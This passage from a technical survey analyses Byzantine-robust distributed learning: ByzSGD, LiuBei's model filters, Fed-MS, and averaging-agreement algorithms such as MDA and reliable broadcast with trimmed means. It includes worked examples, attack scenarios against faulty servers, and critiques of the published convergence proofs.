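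For three Byzantine servers, the guaranteed method needs 16 servers, while ByzSGD needs 11. An operator who wants fewer servers can prevent equivocation instead. In 2004, Abraham, Amit and Dolev showed that 3f + 1 machines are enough for approximate agreement if they use reliable broadcast. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* applies this to training by combining reliable broadcast with a coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values in each coordinate and averages the rest. This also needs only 3f + 1 machines, but the broadcast adds rounds of messages.

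The delivery assumption also weakens the claim that ByzSGD's problem is easier than consensus. Gabriel Bracha and Sam Toueg proved in 1985 that, under a similar random-delivery assumption, a protocol can reach exact agreement with probability 1 as long as fewer than a third of the machines are Byzantine. Exact agreement is therefore also possible when delivery is as random as ByzSGD requires. The remaining argument for ByzSGD is the practical one that it needs fewer rounds of communication.

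### When workers have different data

The proof assumes that all workers draw their training examples independently from the same distribution. This is reasonable for a company that shuffles one dataset and splits it across its own machines, but not for the hospital or bank branches that El-Mhamdi and colleagues use to motivate their work, since patients and customers differ from place to place. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) note in *Fixing by Mixing* that identical distributions are rare in practice.

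Suppose the gradients 0, 1 and 2 in the earlier example came from three hospitals that each used all of their data. These gradients would be exact, and would differ only because the hospitals' patients differ. A Byzantine worker could still drive the two servers apart by 0.1, and larger mini-batches would not help because there would be no sampling noise to reduce.

The servers could still bring their models together. Differences between datasets add a third part to the spread of the gradients, but this part, like the noise, is multiplied by the learning rate before it enters the drift. As long as it stays bounded, the drift goes to zero with the learning rate. Making sure the models move in a useful direction is harder, because MDA may discard an unusual hospital's gradient as an outlier and replace it with a Byzantine one that looks more typical.

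Waiting for only a quorum creates another problem, which the assumption of identically distributed data hides. Under that assumption, leaving out five of 18 gradients only makes the average noisier. But if the five slowest workers are always the same small hospitals, the servers may never learn from those hospitals' patients, even if no machine is Byzantine.

*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* proves limits on what any algorithm can achieve when the data differ across machines and some machines are Byzantine, so no improvement to ByzSGD could remove the difficulty entirely. El-Mhamdi and colleagues list data with different distributions among the open questions for systems without central servers.

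### A gradient that must stay large and go to zero

ByzSGD's main theorem states that the gradient at every correct server's model goes to zero. One of its assumptions is that, at every correct server,

‖∇L(θ_t)‖ ≥ 9(n_w − f_w)σ′ + C · d · l²/ρ

for some constant C. The right-hand side is a fixed positive number, so a gradient that always satisfies the assumption cannot go to zero. The theorem and its assumptions contradict each other.

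The proof uses this assumption to show that a server's movement over a step, including the exchange, points downhill on average. Noise and the exchange can both push the model in another direction, and the lower bound ensures that the true gradient outweighs them.

The exchange still matters when the learning rate is tiny and the servers are very close together. The distance between servers and the length of a gradient step both shrink in proportion to the learning rate, so the exchange can displace a model by a constant multiple of the step length, however small the learning rate becomes.

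The second term on the right-hand side appears to rest on a slip. According to the central inequality, the drift that each step adds through noise is 6d · η_t · (n_w − f_w) · σ′. When the proof later calculates the remaining distance between the servers, it uses 3d · η_t · l in place of this quantity. The first expression is proportional to the noise and the second does not contain it. With the right expression, the term C · d · l²/ρ becomes a constant times

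d · (n_w − f_w) · σ′/ρ

The lower bound is then proportional to σ′. If workers could compute exact gradients from identical data, the bound would be zero and the contradiction would disappear. This is expected because correct workers with the same model would send identical gradients, and MDA would output that gradient whatever a minority of Byzantine workers sent.

With ordinary mini-batches, the noise and the contradiction both remain. Even without the second term, the condition is very strict. With 18 workers, five of them Byzantine, the first term is 117σ′, while MDA's own noise condition requires a gradient only about 0.77 times the standard deviation of the noise. The corrected second term is far larger, since the factor d · (n_w − f_w)/ρ is close to six billion for 1.76 million parameters and ρ = 1/256.

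Some large neural networks can fit every training example perfectly, and when they do, the noise disappears near the minimum along with the gradient. If a theorem's limit on the noise were relative to the gradient, the gradient could then go to zero. But with these constants, the noise would have to be billions of times smaller than the gradient throughout.

A more defensible reading is that the lower bound marks where guaranteed progress ends. As long as the gradient exceeds it, the correct servers move downhill on average, but closer to a minimum the proof no longer guarantees anything. El-Mhamdi and colleagues similarly write, when discussing their experiments, that MDA brings the model only into a ball around a local minimum. That agrees with the results for Byzantine workers and a correct server, but not with a gradient that goes to zero.

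### The journal version

In the abstract of the 2022 journal version, El-Mhamdi and colleagues more carefully write that the median exchange ensures "safe and lively learning", where the 2020 abstract had "learning convergence". In distributed computing, safety means that nothing bad happens, and liveness means that the system keeps making progress. These terms are closer to what the 2020 argument supports, which is that the median never widens the correct range and that training moves forward while the gradient is large enough.

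Besides the more careful claim of optimality mentioned earlier, the abstract now reports an implementation in PyTorch as well as the original one in TensorFlow. It still says that ByzSGD guarantees convergence.

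## Letting workers check the models they receive

In ByzSGD, every worker downloads models from several servers at every step and takes their median. A worker could download less if it could check a single model on its own, and its last model and last gradient give it some evidence for doing so. El Mhamdi and colleagues built LiuBei on this idea in 2019, and the synchronous version of ByzSGD reuses LiuBei's tests. Fed-MS, from 2024, reduces uploads instead. Its clients download a model from every server but upload their own to only one.

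### Predicting the next model

LiuBei's servers collect gradients from all workers, combine them by MDA and update their own copies of the model. Meanwhile, each worker does the following:

1. It applies its own latest gradient to its own model, which gives the prediction θ̂_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t · g_t.
2. It downloads the new model θ_{t+1} from one server. It takes the servers in rotation, from a random starting point.
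3. It computes a gradient g_{t+1} at the downloaded model on a new mini-batch.
4. It runs two tests. If the model passes both, the worker keeps it and sends g_{t+1} to all servers. Otherwise it discards both and tries the next server.

The worker needs the gradient in line 3 for the next step anyway, so checking a good model adds almost no computation. Rejecting a model wastes one download and one gradient computation. Workers keep no list of suspected servers, so they try a Byzantine server again in the next rotation.

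The method needs a synchronous network so that a correct server receives each worker's gradient in time. The server's new model should then resemble the one the worker predicted.

Every T steps, when the servers exchange models, the workers skip the tests and combine the models of all servers. In LiuBei, they combine them by "mean around median", which averages, in each coordinate, the n − f values closest to the median. The result can fall outside the range of the correct servers' values. If three correct servers hold 0, 0 and 1 and a Byzantine server sends −0.5, the median is 0, the three closest values are −0.5, 0 and 0, and their average is about −0.17. The text of the ByzSGD paper replaces this rule with the median, although mean around median still appears in the pseudocode for synchronous workers.

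### The two filters

The Lipschitz filter tests how fast the gradient changes. The worker computes

k = ‖g_{t+1} − g_t‖ / ‖θ̂_{t+1} − θ_t‖

and accepts the model only if

k ≤ quantile_{(n_ps − f_ps)/n_ps} {K}

where K is the list of coefficients from all earlier steps. With four servers, one of them Byzantine, k must not exceed the value that separates the lowest 75% of past coefficients from the rest. This quantile rule is why the filter needs n_ps > 3f_ps.

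The other filter limits the distance between the downloaded model and the prediction. The LiuBei paper calls it the models filter and the ByzSGD paper the outliers filter. It requires

‖θ̂_{t+1} − θ_{t+1}‖ < η_τ · ‖g_τ‖ · [ (3T + 2)(n_w − f_w) / (4f_w) + 2((t − 1) mod T) ]

where τ is the step of the latest exchange between servers. Both papers print T · (t mod T) in place of τ. For t = 10 and T = 333 that would be step 3,330, which lies in the future, so the formula presumably means the last multiple of T.

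The factor η_τ · ‖g_τ‖ is the length of one step by a single worker, and the bracket is the number of such steps the filter allows. The 3T term covers the distance that may remain between correct models after an exchange, and the 2 beside it covers the difference between MDA's output and the worker's own gradient. The last term adds two step lengths for every step since the exchange.

This limit is loose. With 20 workers, f_w = 8 and T = 333, a model can be 375 step lengths from the prediction just after an exchange and still pass, and over 1,000 just before the next. With f_w = 1, the limit starts at 4,755 step lengths. Preparing for fewer Byzantine workers makes the filter on servers looser, because MDA then tolerates much noisier gradients and the limit has to allow for them.

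### A false model for each filter

El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that neither filter is enough alone. Suppose the loss near its minimum is θ²/2, so the gradient at θ is θ. The learning rate is 0.001, T is 333, and f_w is 1 out of 20 workers. Shortly after an exchange, a worker holds the model 10 and computes the exact gradient, 10. A step from there has length 0.01, so the worker predicts that the next model will be 9.99. The distance limit is about 47.5. The loss also has a much worse valley further out, where the gradient at 1,000 is also 9.99.

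| Model received | Distance from prediction | Gradient there | k | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 (correct) | 0 | 9.99 | 1 | Passes both filters |
| −9.99 | 19.98 | −9.99 | 1,999 | Fails the Lipschitz filter |
| 1,000 | 990.01 | 9.99 | 1 | Fails the distance filter |

The model −9.99 is on the far side of the minimum, so a gradient computed there would move the servers away from the minimum. The distance filter accepts this model, but the gradient has changed sign, which makes k about 2,000 times its usual value. The Lipschitz filter accepts the model 1,000 because it checks only gradients.

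A false model that passes both checks must be fairly close to the prediction and have a gradient similar to the last one. This limits the damage because the worker sends the servers only its gradient. In the worst remaining attack that El Mhamdi and colleagues consider, a server sends a nearly correct model whose gradient is too small to make much progress. Workers start their rotations at different servers, so others are using correct models at the same time.

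### What noise does to the filters

This reasoning works well for exact gradients. With mini-batches, the Lipschitz filter becomes much weaker.

Since the prediction differs from the old model by η_t · g_t, the coefficient is simply

k = ‖g_{t+1} − g_t‖ / (η_t · ‖g_t‖)

and sampling noise changes the gradient from one step to the next even if the model stays the same. With one Byzantine worker out of 20, MDA's noise condition permits noise up to 9.5 times as long as the true gradient. Suppose it is nine times as long and the model has many parameters, so that the noise in two mini-batches points in nearly unrelated directions. Two gradients at the same model then differ by about √(2 · 81) ≈ 12.7 times the length of the true gradient. If a Byzantine server sends a model where the true gradient has the opposite direction, the difference is √(162 + 4) ≈ 12.9 times that length, only about 1%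 more. A false model like −9.99 would pass both filters almost as often as a correct one. If the noise is only as long as the true gradient, the reversal raises k by 73%, and the filter has a good chance of catching it.

The papers' convergence proofs require a falling learning rate, which causes a different problem for the filter. When noise dominates, k is roughly proportional to 1/η_t, so it rises as the learning rate falls, but the filter compares it with coefficients from the whole run. If the learning rate falls as 1/t, the 75% quantile at step 1,000 is about the value that was typical at step 750, and a typical correct model's k is a third higher. The worker would reject most correct models, and its loop has no limit on the number of attempts. Comparing k · η_t with its own past values, or using only recent steps, would probably avoid this.

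The synchronous proof in both papers is also circular. It assumes that the lengths of the workers' gradients go to zero, uses this to show that the correct servers' models converge to one another, and from that derives that the gradient goes to zero. A falling learning rate might make the models converge to one another without that assumption, but it would still be necessary to prove that the gradient goes to zero.

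### How often the filters were wrong

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested LiuBei with four servers, one of them Byzantine. In separate runs, the Byzantine server multiplied a correct model by a negative number, set a random 10% of the weights to zero, replaced the weights with random numbers, or multiplied every weight by 1.035. Training reached the same accuracy as it did without an attack. No false model passed both filters, though some passed one.

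These results are encouraging, but the four attacks were fairly simple. None involved searching for a model just inside both limits, as an adversary that knows the filters would do. The team also tested Byzantine workers and Byzantine servers in separate experiments, so the results don't cover an adversary that controls both.

A filter can also reject correct models. Without an attack, the workers wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of the models they downloaded in the first 500 steps. This is surprisingly low, because a filter that accepts the lowest 75% of past coefficients should reject about a quarter of correct models if the coefficients neither rise nor fall over time. Either the coefficients fell during those 500 steps or the program accepted models that the formula would have rejected.

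El-Mhamdi and colleagues repeated the measurement for synchronous ByzSGD with an active Byzantine server. Sign reversal wasted up to 25% of the bandwidth, and the waste was greatest when the servers exchanged models every 50 steps or less often. Under the other attacks, wrongly rejected models made up at most 3.5% of the total. The team considers 25% an upper limit because one server in four was Byzantine. The Lipschitz filter is designed to reject that share, but the distance filter could reject more. The experiment also used one server fewer than the 3f_ps + 2 that the paper requires.

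Under sign reversal, accuracy fluctuated more near the end of training when exchanges were rare. The interval between exchanges should hardly have mattered if workers had accepted only correct models and the correct servers had held nearly the same model. Some false models may therefore have passed both filters in these later runs.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect each worker to download an average of n_ps + f_ps models in n_ps steps, or five models in four steps in this set-up. They give a maximum of f_ps + 1 models per step, but this assumes that the worker accepts the first correct model it tries.

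### Fed-MS: many downloads, one upload

Qi and colleagues designed Fed-MS for edge networks. In each round:

1. Every client takes several SGD steps on its own data.
2. It uploads the resulting model to one server, chosen at random.
3. Each server averages the models it has received and sends the average to all clients.
4. In each coordinate, every client discards the f_ps highest and f_ps lowest of the n_ps values it receives and averages the rest. It starts the next round from this trimmed mean.

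With ten servers, two of them Byzantine, the client drops the two highest and two lowest values and averages the remaining six. Each remaining value lies within the range of the correct servers' values, whatever the Byzantine servers send.

Fed-MS servers rebuild the model from the clients' uploads each round instead of keeping their own, so differences between correct servers cannot build up over many rounds as they do in LiuBei or ByzSGD. The clients carry the model forward, and they all start from the same one unless a Byzantine server equivocates.

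Qi and colleagues call the single upload sparse uploading. With 50 clients and ten servers, it reduces the uploads from 500 to 50, the same as with one server. The clients still download 500 models, so the total number of transfers falls only from 1,000 to 550, compared with 100 in ordinary federated learning. A wireless server may reach many clients with one broadcast, which would reduce the number of transmissions needed for the downloads.

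Random choice can also leave a server without any uploads. With these numbers, this happens to at least one of the ten servers in about one of every 20 rounds, and the algorithm does not specify what that server should send.

### Does Fed-MS converge at a rate of 1/T?

Qi and colleagues state that the expected loss approaches its minimum at a rate of O(1/T), where T is now the number of training rounds. In the notation used here, their bound after t local steps is

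E[L(θ_t)] − L* ≤ l / (2μ(γ + t)) · (4V + γμ²‖θ_0 − θ*‖²)

Here θ* is the best model, L* is its loss, and μ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss. If each client takes m steps per round, γ is the larger of 8l/μ and m. V adds up the sources of error, and Byzantine servers contribute

4n_ps / (n_ps − 2f_ps)² · m²G²

to it, where G limits the length of the gradients. For ten servers, this is 1.1 · m²G² with two Byzantine servers and 10 · m²G² with four. Sparse uploading adds only 0.33 · m²G² with 50 clients, and the local steps themselves add 8 · m²G². The paper allows up to half of the servers to be Byzantine, but at exactly half the denominator is zero and trimming leaves nothing to average, so Fed-MS needs n_ps ≥ 2f_ps + 1.

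The theorem assumes that every client's loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as much as a simple bowl. It also assumes limits on the variance of the sampling noise and the length of the gradients. Neural networks do not have convex losses. Even for a strongly convex loss, the gradient grows without limit far from the minimum, so the assumption about gradient length can hold only within a bounded region.

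The proof has a more serious problem. It combines the error a from the clients' filter with the remaining distance b from the best model using the inequality ‖a + b‖² ≤ ‖a‖² + ‖b‖². This holds on average if a is unbiased random noise, but an adversary can choose the direction of a. For example, if a = b = 1, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2.

An attack by one Byzantine server out of five shows the effect. The loss is θ²/2, and each client takes one step per round with learning rate η. Because of sampling noise, the averages at the four correct servers differ from the exact update by −2η, −η, η and 2η. The Byzantine server sends a very high number in every round. The clients discard this number and the lowest correct value, and the errors in the remaining three values average 2η/3. The model therefore changes by −η(θ − 2/3) per round and settles at 2/3 instead of 0. A smaller learning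 rate makes the model settle more slowly, but still at 2/3.

The stated rate therefore does not hold in general when servers are Byzantine and gradients are noisy. Like other robust rules, Fed-MS should reach a neighbourhood of the best model, whose size depends on how much the correct servers' averages differ.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues trained MobileNet V2, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten classes. They used 50 clients and ten servers. In the main experiments, two of the servers were Byzantine. These servers added noise to their averages, sent random numbers between −10 and 10, partly reversed the latest update, or sent the average from two rounds earlier.

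Fed-MS reached 73% to 76% accuracy after 60 epochs under these attacks, though the paper's introduction gives a range of 70% to 76%. Without a defence, accuracy fell to about 10% in the worst cases, which is no better than guessing. Other attacks did less damage. With added noise, undefended training reached 48% with one Byzantine server and 25% with three. With no Byzantine servers, both methods reached about 75%, so trimming barely lowered accuracy.

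One of the attacks was probably not run as described. In the printed formula, the server meant to reverse the update undoes only 60% of it, so its model still moves in the right direction. Two such servers out of ten should slow training only slightly, but accuracy without a defense stayed below 20%.

Clients also need a good estimate of f_ps. When two servers were Byzantine but clients discarded only one value from each end, accuracy stayed below 20% under the random-number and reversal attacks. Chen and colleagues found that underestimating the number of Byzantine clients is dangerous too.

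Differences between the clients' data had a smaller effect. With the most uneven split tested, Fed-MS reached about 70%, around eight percentage points less than with nearly identical data.

### If some clients are Byzantine too

All clients in these experiments were correct, and Qi and colleagues leave Byzantine clients to future work. Suppose a fifth of the 50 clients are Byzantine but still upload to one random server each. A server that receives five uploads has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one from a Byzantine client. Correct servers take a plain average, so one false upload lets the adversary control the result. In a typical round, five of the eight correct servers would send out false models.

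A robust aggregation rule at the servers helps, but it needs a correct majority among the uploads. If each of the five clients is Byzantine with probability 0.2, the chance of three or more Byzantine uploads is

10 · 0.2³ · 0.8² + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

At least one of the eight correct servers would have a Byzantine majority in about 38% of rounds, even though the probability for each server seems small. Clients would then receive false models from three or more servers but discard only two values from each end.

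The actual risk is higher because the number of uploads per server varies. Some servers receive uploads from only two or four clients, and a tie also leaves them without a correct majority. With 40 correct and ten Byzantine clients choosing servers at random, a given server lacks a correct majority in about 11% of rounds.

Byzantine clients can also choose their servers deliberately. Even if each uploads only once, ten of them could send five false models to each of two correct servers, outnumbering the roughly four correct models each server receives. The adversary would then control four of the ten servers in most rounds.

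Mladenovic (2024) met the same problem in *Robustness Against Untargeted Attacks of Multi-Server Federated Learning for Image Classification*, which studies a system with several honest servers that each reach only nearby clients. All the attackers could be near one server, so each server had to prepare for as many Byzantine clients as the whole system contained. In Fed-MS, a server that receives five uploads would have to prepare for ten Byzantine ones, which no aggregation rule can do. Mladenovic adapted six defences, including the median and Krum, to multiple servers. All six lost accuracy when attackers sent updates that were no further from the correct ones than those were from each other.

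A shared random seed could solve the assignment problem. If the seed determines which client uploads to which server, and changes every round, servers can reject all other uploads. Each client could also upload to three servers instead of one. A server would then receive uploads from 15 clients on average, and with exactly 15 the chance of a Byzantine majority falls from 5.8% to 0.4%. The extra uploads raise total traffic only from 550 to 650 vectors per round, because downloads make up most of it. The servers would still need a robust rule, and its noise condition would apply to groups of 15 clients instead of 50.

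### Later methods for both kinds of fault

Much recent work still assumes a trusted server. For example, *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) studies how quickly training can converge "under a trusted server" when some clients are Byzantine and the system must also hide each client's contribution.

*Robust and Secure Aggregation Scheme for Federated Learning*, by Tang, Li and colleagues, addresses systems that divide trust among several servers. The scheme is designed to resist two attacks that Fed-MS does not prevent. In the first, a malicious server refuses to aggregate valid gradients or ends the protocol. In the second, servers and clients under common control try to evade the checks on gradients and insert a backdoor.

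Of the 2025 and 2026 methods discussed so far, DFL-C by Li, Bhujel and colleagues protects most completely against both faulty servers and faulty workers, and it needs neither trusted hardware nor non-colluding servers. However, it relies on an agreement protocol, which is slow for larger models, instead of the workers' own tests.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Models a worker downloads per step | Servers it uploads to | Servers needed | Network | Tolerates Byzantine workers |
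|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiuBei | Usually 1, all at an exchange | All | 3f_ps + 1 | Synchronous | Yes |
| Synchronous ByzSGD | Usually 1, all at an exchange | All | 3f_ps + 2 | Synchronous | Yes |
| Fed-MS | All | 1 | 2f_ps + 1 | Synchronous | No |
| Asynchronous ByzSGD | At least 2f_ps + 2 | All | 3f_ps + 2 | Asynchronous | Yes |

A "step" in Fed-MS is a whole round with several local SGD steps, so its clients also communicate less often.

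For f_ps = 3, a LiuBei worker normally transfers 11 vectors per step: one model and ten gradients. A Fed-MS client transfers eight: seven downloads and one upload. If each client made three uploads, as suggested above, it would transfer ten vectors, still fewer than a LiuBei worker. Fed-MS would then have some protection against Byzantine clients if its servers also used a robust rule.

Combining LiuBei's single download with Fed-MS's single upload would reduce each worker's transfers to two per round, as in ordinary training. But each server would then receive uploads from different workers, so the models from correct servers would differ more. The filters would need looser limits to accept these models, which would also let more false models through.

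## Removing the separate server role

A system can also do without dedicated servers. Each of n machines keeps its own copy of the model, trains on its own data and aggregates what the others send it. A Byzantine machine can then send false gradients and false models at the same time, so a single bound f on the number of Byzantine machines covers both kinds of fault.

*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) works out what such a system can achieve in an asynchronous network. The adversary may delay any message, but not forever, so the results do not need ByzSGD's assumption about delivery patterns. Each machine's data may also come from a different distribution.

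### Averaging agreement

Their analysis rests on a problem they call averaging agreement. Each of the h = n − f correct machines starts with a vector x_i and ends with a vector y_i. Let Δ(x) be the largest distance between two correct machines' starting vectors, and x̄ the average of those vectors. A deterministic algorithm solves C-averaging agreement if, for any N chosen in advance and any behaviour of the Byzantine machines,

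Δ(y) ≤ Δ(x) / 2^N and ‖ȳ − x̄‖ ≤ C · Δ(x)

The correct machines' values can thus get arbitrarily close together, while C limits how far the adversary can shift their average. If the machines start with 0, 1 and 2 and C is 0.25, the average of their outputs lies between 0.5 and 1.5. For a randomised algorithm, the two limits apply to the expected squared distances.

The strict form of approximate agreement keeps every output in the region spanned by the correct vectors. Two points in that region can be as far apart as Δ(x), so the strict form ensures only C = 1. Averaging agreement allows outputs outside the region, so the number of machines doesn't have to grow with d.

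### Learning is as hard as agreeing

El-Mhamdi and colleagues define the learning problem in matching terms. The correct machines' models must end within a chosen distance δ of one another. At the average of these models, the gradient of the correct machines' average loss must be no longer than

(1 + δ) · C · K

where K is the largest difference between two correct machines' exact gradients at the same model. Both limits are root mean squares. K measures how much the machines' data differ, and it is zero if all the data come from one distribution.

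Any algorithm for averaging agreement can be turned into a learning algorithm with the same C. At step t:

1. Every machine computes a gradient on a mini-batch of its own data.
2. The machines run averaging agreement on the gradients, with N large enough to reduce their spread to at most 1/t of what it was.
3. Each machine updates its model with its own result.
4. The machines run averaging agreement on the models with N = 1, which halves the distance between them.

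The learning rate is constant, so if line 2 always left the same disagreement, the models would settle at a fixed distance from one another. Because the disagreement shrinks, the distance between models falls in proportion to 1/t. ByzSGD relies on a falling learning rate to shrink this distance.

The adversary can still shift the average gradient by C times the spread of the correct gradients. Once the models are close and the mini-batches are large, nearly all of that spread comes from differences in the data, which leaves an error of about C · K. Halving δ takes about eight times as many steps, with mini-batches up to four times as large.

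If all the data come from one distribution, the machines can skip line 2. Each takes a step with its own gradient, and they run agreement only on the models, so false gradients never enter the computation. With large enough mini-batches, the final gradient can be as small as the designer wants.

The theorem also works in the other direction, so machines can use a learning algorithm to agree on vectors. Machine i, which holds the vector x_i, uses the loss ½‖θ − x_i‖², whose gradient is θ − x_i. Two machines' gradients differ by the difference between their vectors, so K = Δ(x). The gradient of the average loss is θ − x̄, so a limit on its length also limits the distance between θ and the true average x̄. With the vectors 0, 1 and 2, the average loss has its minimum at 1.

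The proof chooses δ from Δ(x), which no machine knows, so this direction is more useful as a way to prove limits than as a protocol. It means if no algorithm can solve averaging agreement with some C, then no learning algorithm can achieve that C either.

### Repeated MDA: 6f + 1 machines

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose two algorithms. In the simpler one, every machine sends its vector to all the others, waits for n − f vectors and applies MDA to them. It then repeats these steps with the resulting vector.

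To see how much closer one round brings two correct machines, compare the groups of n − 2f vectors that MDA selects for them. Each group may contain f false vectors. Both groups also share at least one correct vector, and every member of a group lies within Δ of it, so a false vector in one group is at most 2Δ from a false vector in the other. Up to 2f of the correct vectors may also differ between the groups, by at most Δ each. The two averages therefore differ by at most

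(f · 2Δ + 2f · Δ) / (n − 2f) = 4f / (n − 2f) · Δ

This is less than Δ only if n > 6f. With seven machines, one of them Byzantine, each round reduces the distance to at most four fifths of its previous value, so four rounds are enough to halve it.

Six machines are too few. Suppose the five correct ones hold −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. For a machine at −1, the adversary delays one of the 1s and sends −1.99, so the machine has −1.99, −1, −1, 0 and 1. The four closest values are the lowest four, and their average is −0.9975. The adversary does the reverse to the machines at 1, which end at 0.9975. The gap between the two groups shrinks by 0.25%, and a false value closer to −2 would shrink it less.

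The bound holds even if a Byzantine machine sends a different vector to each recipient, so this algorithm needs no protection against equivocation. A machine that computes gradients also has one vector it can trust, its own, which a dedicated server lacks. It can discard the f vectors furthest from its own and average the rest, which avoids MDA's search through all subsets but requires n ≥ 7f + 1.

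### Reliable broadcast

The other algorithm tolerates more faults by preventing equivocation. Like DFL-C, it uses reliable broadcast, so the correct machines all accept the same vector from a sender or all accept none. In the standard version, which Gabriel Bracha published in the 1980s, a broadcast works as follows:

1. The sender sends its vector to every machine.
2. Each machine sends everyone an "echo" of the first version it receives.
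3. A machine that has n − f echoes of the same version sends everyone a "ready" message for it. If it has not yet sent one, it also does so after receiving f + 1 ready messages for that version.
4. A machine accepts a version once it has 2f + 1 ready messages for it.

Suppose there are four machines, A, B, C and D, and D is Byzantine. D sends 0.5 to A and B but 1.5 to C. A version needs three echoes, and only C and D can echo 1.5, so that version fails. A and B echo 0.5, and D sends the third echo to A alone. A now sends a ready message. If D does nothing more, nobody accepts anything. If D sends a ready message to B, then B has two ready messages and sends its own. C receives ready messages from A and B and sends one too, and all three accept 0.5.

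If n ≥ 3f + 1, two versions can never both pass line 3, as with the servers' reports in DFL-C. A machine that accepts a version has ready messages from at least f + 1 correct machines. Those messages eventually reach every machine and cause every other correct machine to send a ready message too.

D can still choose any false value, as long as it is the same for everyone. In an asynchronous network, the correct machines may also start computing with different sets of accepted vectors. Abraham, Amit and Dolev's 2004 method limits this difference. Each machine publishes a list of the first n − f vectors it accepted. When a second machine has accepted every vector on that list, it counts the first machine as a witness. Each machine waits until it has n − f witnesses before it starts computing. Any two correct machines then have a correct witness in common, and therefore at least n − f vectors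 in common.

A synchronous network allows a shorter procedure. *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls* (Melnyk, 2026) describes one with two rounds. The machines send their vectors in the first round and forward everything they received in the second. Each machine then accepts a vector if at least n − f machines report it. Two correct machines cannot accept different versions of the same sender's vector, although one may accept a vector that another does not.

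Bracha's protocol takes many messages. With ten machines, one broadcast takes 9 messages in line 1, 90 echoes, and 90 ready messages. Ten broadcasts take 1,890 messages, compared with 90 if the machines sent one another their vectors directly. Most of these messages can carry hashes instead of vectors.

### Trimmed means: 3f + 1 machines

After the broadcasts, each machine takes a trimmed mean, as Fed-MS clients do, dropping the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate, and starts the next round with the result. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this method RB-TM, for reliable broadcast and trimmed mean.

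Suppose A, B and C hold 0, 1 and 2, and D broadcasts 5. A machine with all four values keeps 1 and 2 and outputs 1.5, while a machine with only 0, 1 and 2 outputs 1. The largest gap between correct values falls from 2 to 0.5. In general, the values that two machines keep differ in at most f places, and the range of correct values in each coordinate shrinks to at most f/(n − 2f) of its previous size, which is a fraction below 1 if n ≥ 3f + 1.

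No algorithm can work with fewer machines in an asynchronous network. Suppose A holds 0, B holds 1, and a third machine, C, is Byzantine and sends 0 to A and 1 to B. The adversary delays all messages between A and B. As far as A can tell, B may be Byzantine and silent, and the two correct machines, A and C, may both hold 0, so A has to output 0. B has to output 1 for the same reason, so their values never get closer.

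For synchronous networks, El-Mhamdi and colleagues give lower requirements of 4f + 1 for MDA and 2f + 1 for RB-TM. The 2f + 1 bound must depend on digital signatures, because the argument behind Fischer, Lynch and Merritt's 1986 theorem also applies to averaging agreement.

### More faults or a better average

RB-TM tolerates about twice as many Byzantine machines as MDA, but its guarantee about the average is usually weaker. It achieves C = 4f/√h. For MDA, C approaches 3f/h when f is a small share of n. With one Byzantine machine, the formulas give:

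| Machines | C for MDA | C for RB-TM | Lowest possible C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | 2.31 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 2.67 | 1.63 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.33 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The square root in RB-TM's constant comes from treating each coordinate separately. In any one coordinate, the trimmed mean differs from the true average by at most 2f/h times the range of the correct values, which matches the lowest possible C. But different machines may hold the extreme values in different coordinates, so the box that contains all the correct vectors can have a diagonal up to 2√h times the largest distance between any two of them.

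A constant near or above 1 is a weak guarantee for learning. A machine that trained alone until its own gradient was zero would have an average-loss gradient of at most K · (h − 1)/h. With one Byzantine machine, MDA's guarantee is better than this only when there are at least ten machines, and RB-TM's only when there are at least 19. Smaller groups still end up with a common model, and the algorithms may do much better than their worst-case constants, but the theorem does not guarantee these groups a better model than training alone.

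### When unusual data look like a lie

If the machines' data differ, an unusual but correct gradient can be impossible to distinguish from a false one.

Suppose seven hospitals share a synchronous network and one may be Byzantine. Six of them report 0 and one reports 1. If the 1 is a lie, all the correct hospitals hold 0 and the result has to be 0. If the 1 is an accurate report from a hospital with unusual patients, and one of the hospitals reporting 0 is Byzantine, the average over the correct hospitals is 1/6. The reports are the same in both cases, so any algorithm that returns 0 in the first case is wrong by 1/6 in the second. In general, no synchronous algorithm can achieve a C below f/h.

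Delays double the unavoidable error. Suppose the six correct hospitals hold 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Byzantine hospital reports 0, and the adversary delays the messages from one of the hospitals holding 1. The hospitals holding 0 then see five 0s and one 1. The 1 could be false and the missing hospital could hold 0, so they must output 0. The other correct hospitals must end close to them, so the result is about 0, although the correct average is 1/3. This error of 1/3 matches the lower bound of 2f/h that El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove for algorithms that wait for n − f vectors.

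The equivalence means that the same limit holds for training. If each hospital's loss is half the squared distance from its number, the model ends at 0, where the average loss still has a gradient of length 1/3. More steps or larger mini-batches do not reduce it. In a real model, the lost 1s could represent patients with a rare disease, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that filtering outliers may discard minorities.

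A trusted server would not remove this error, since it would receive the same ambiguous reports. The error therefore comes from having faulty workers when the workers' data differ, not from faulty servers.

### Newer agreement methods

Researchers have recently looked for better combinations of fault tolerance, speed and closeness to the correct vectors. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, replaced the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Using the geometric median in MDA without other changes can prevent convergence.

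In an example with ten machines, two are Byzantine, four correct machines are at 0, and the other four are at 1. One Byzantine machine sends 0 only to the machines at 0, and the other sends 1 only to those at 1. A machine at 0 then has five 0s and four 1s. Every group of eight values has the same diameter, so the machine may pick a group with five 0s, whose median is 0. The machines at 1 can stay at 1 in the same way, and this can repeat forever. If the machines took the group's average instead of its median, those at 0 would move to at least 0.375 and those at 1 to at most 0.625.

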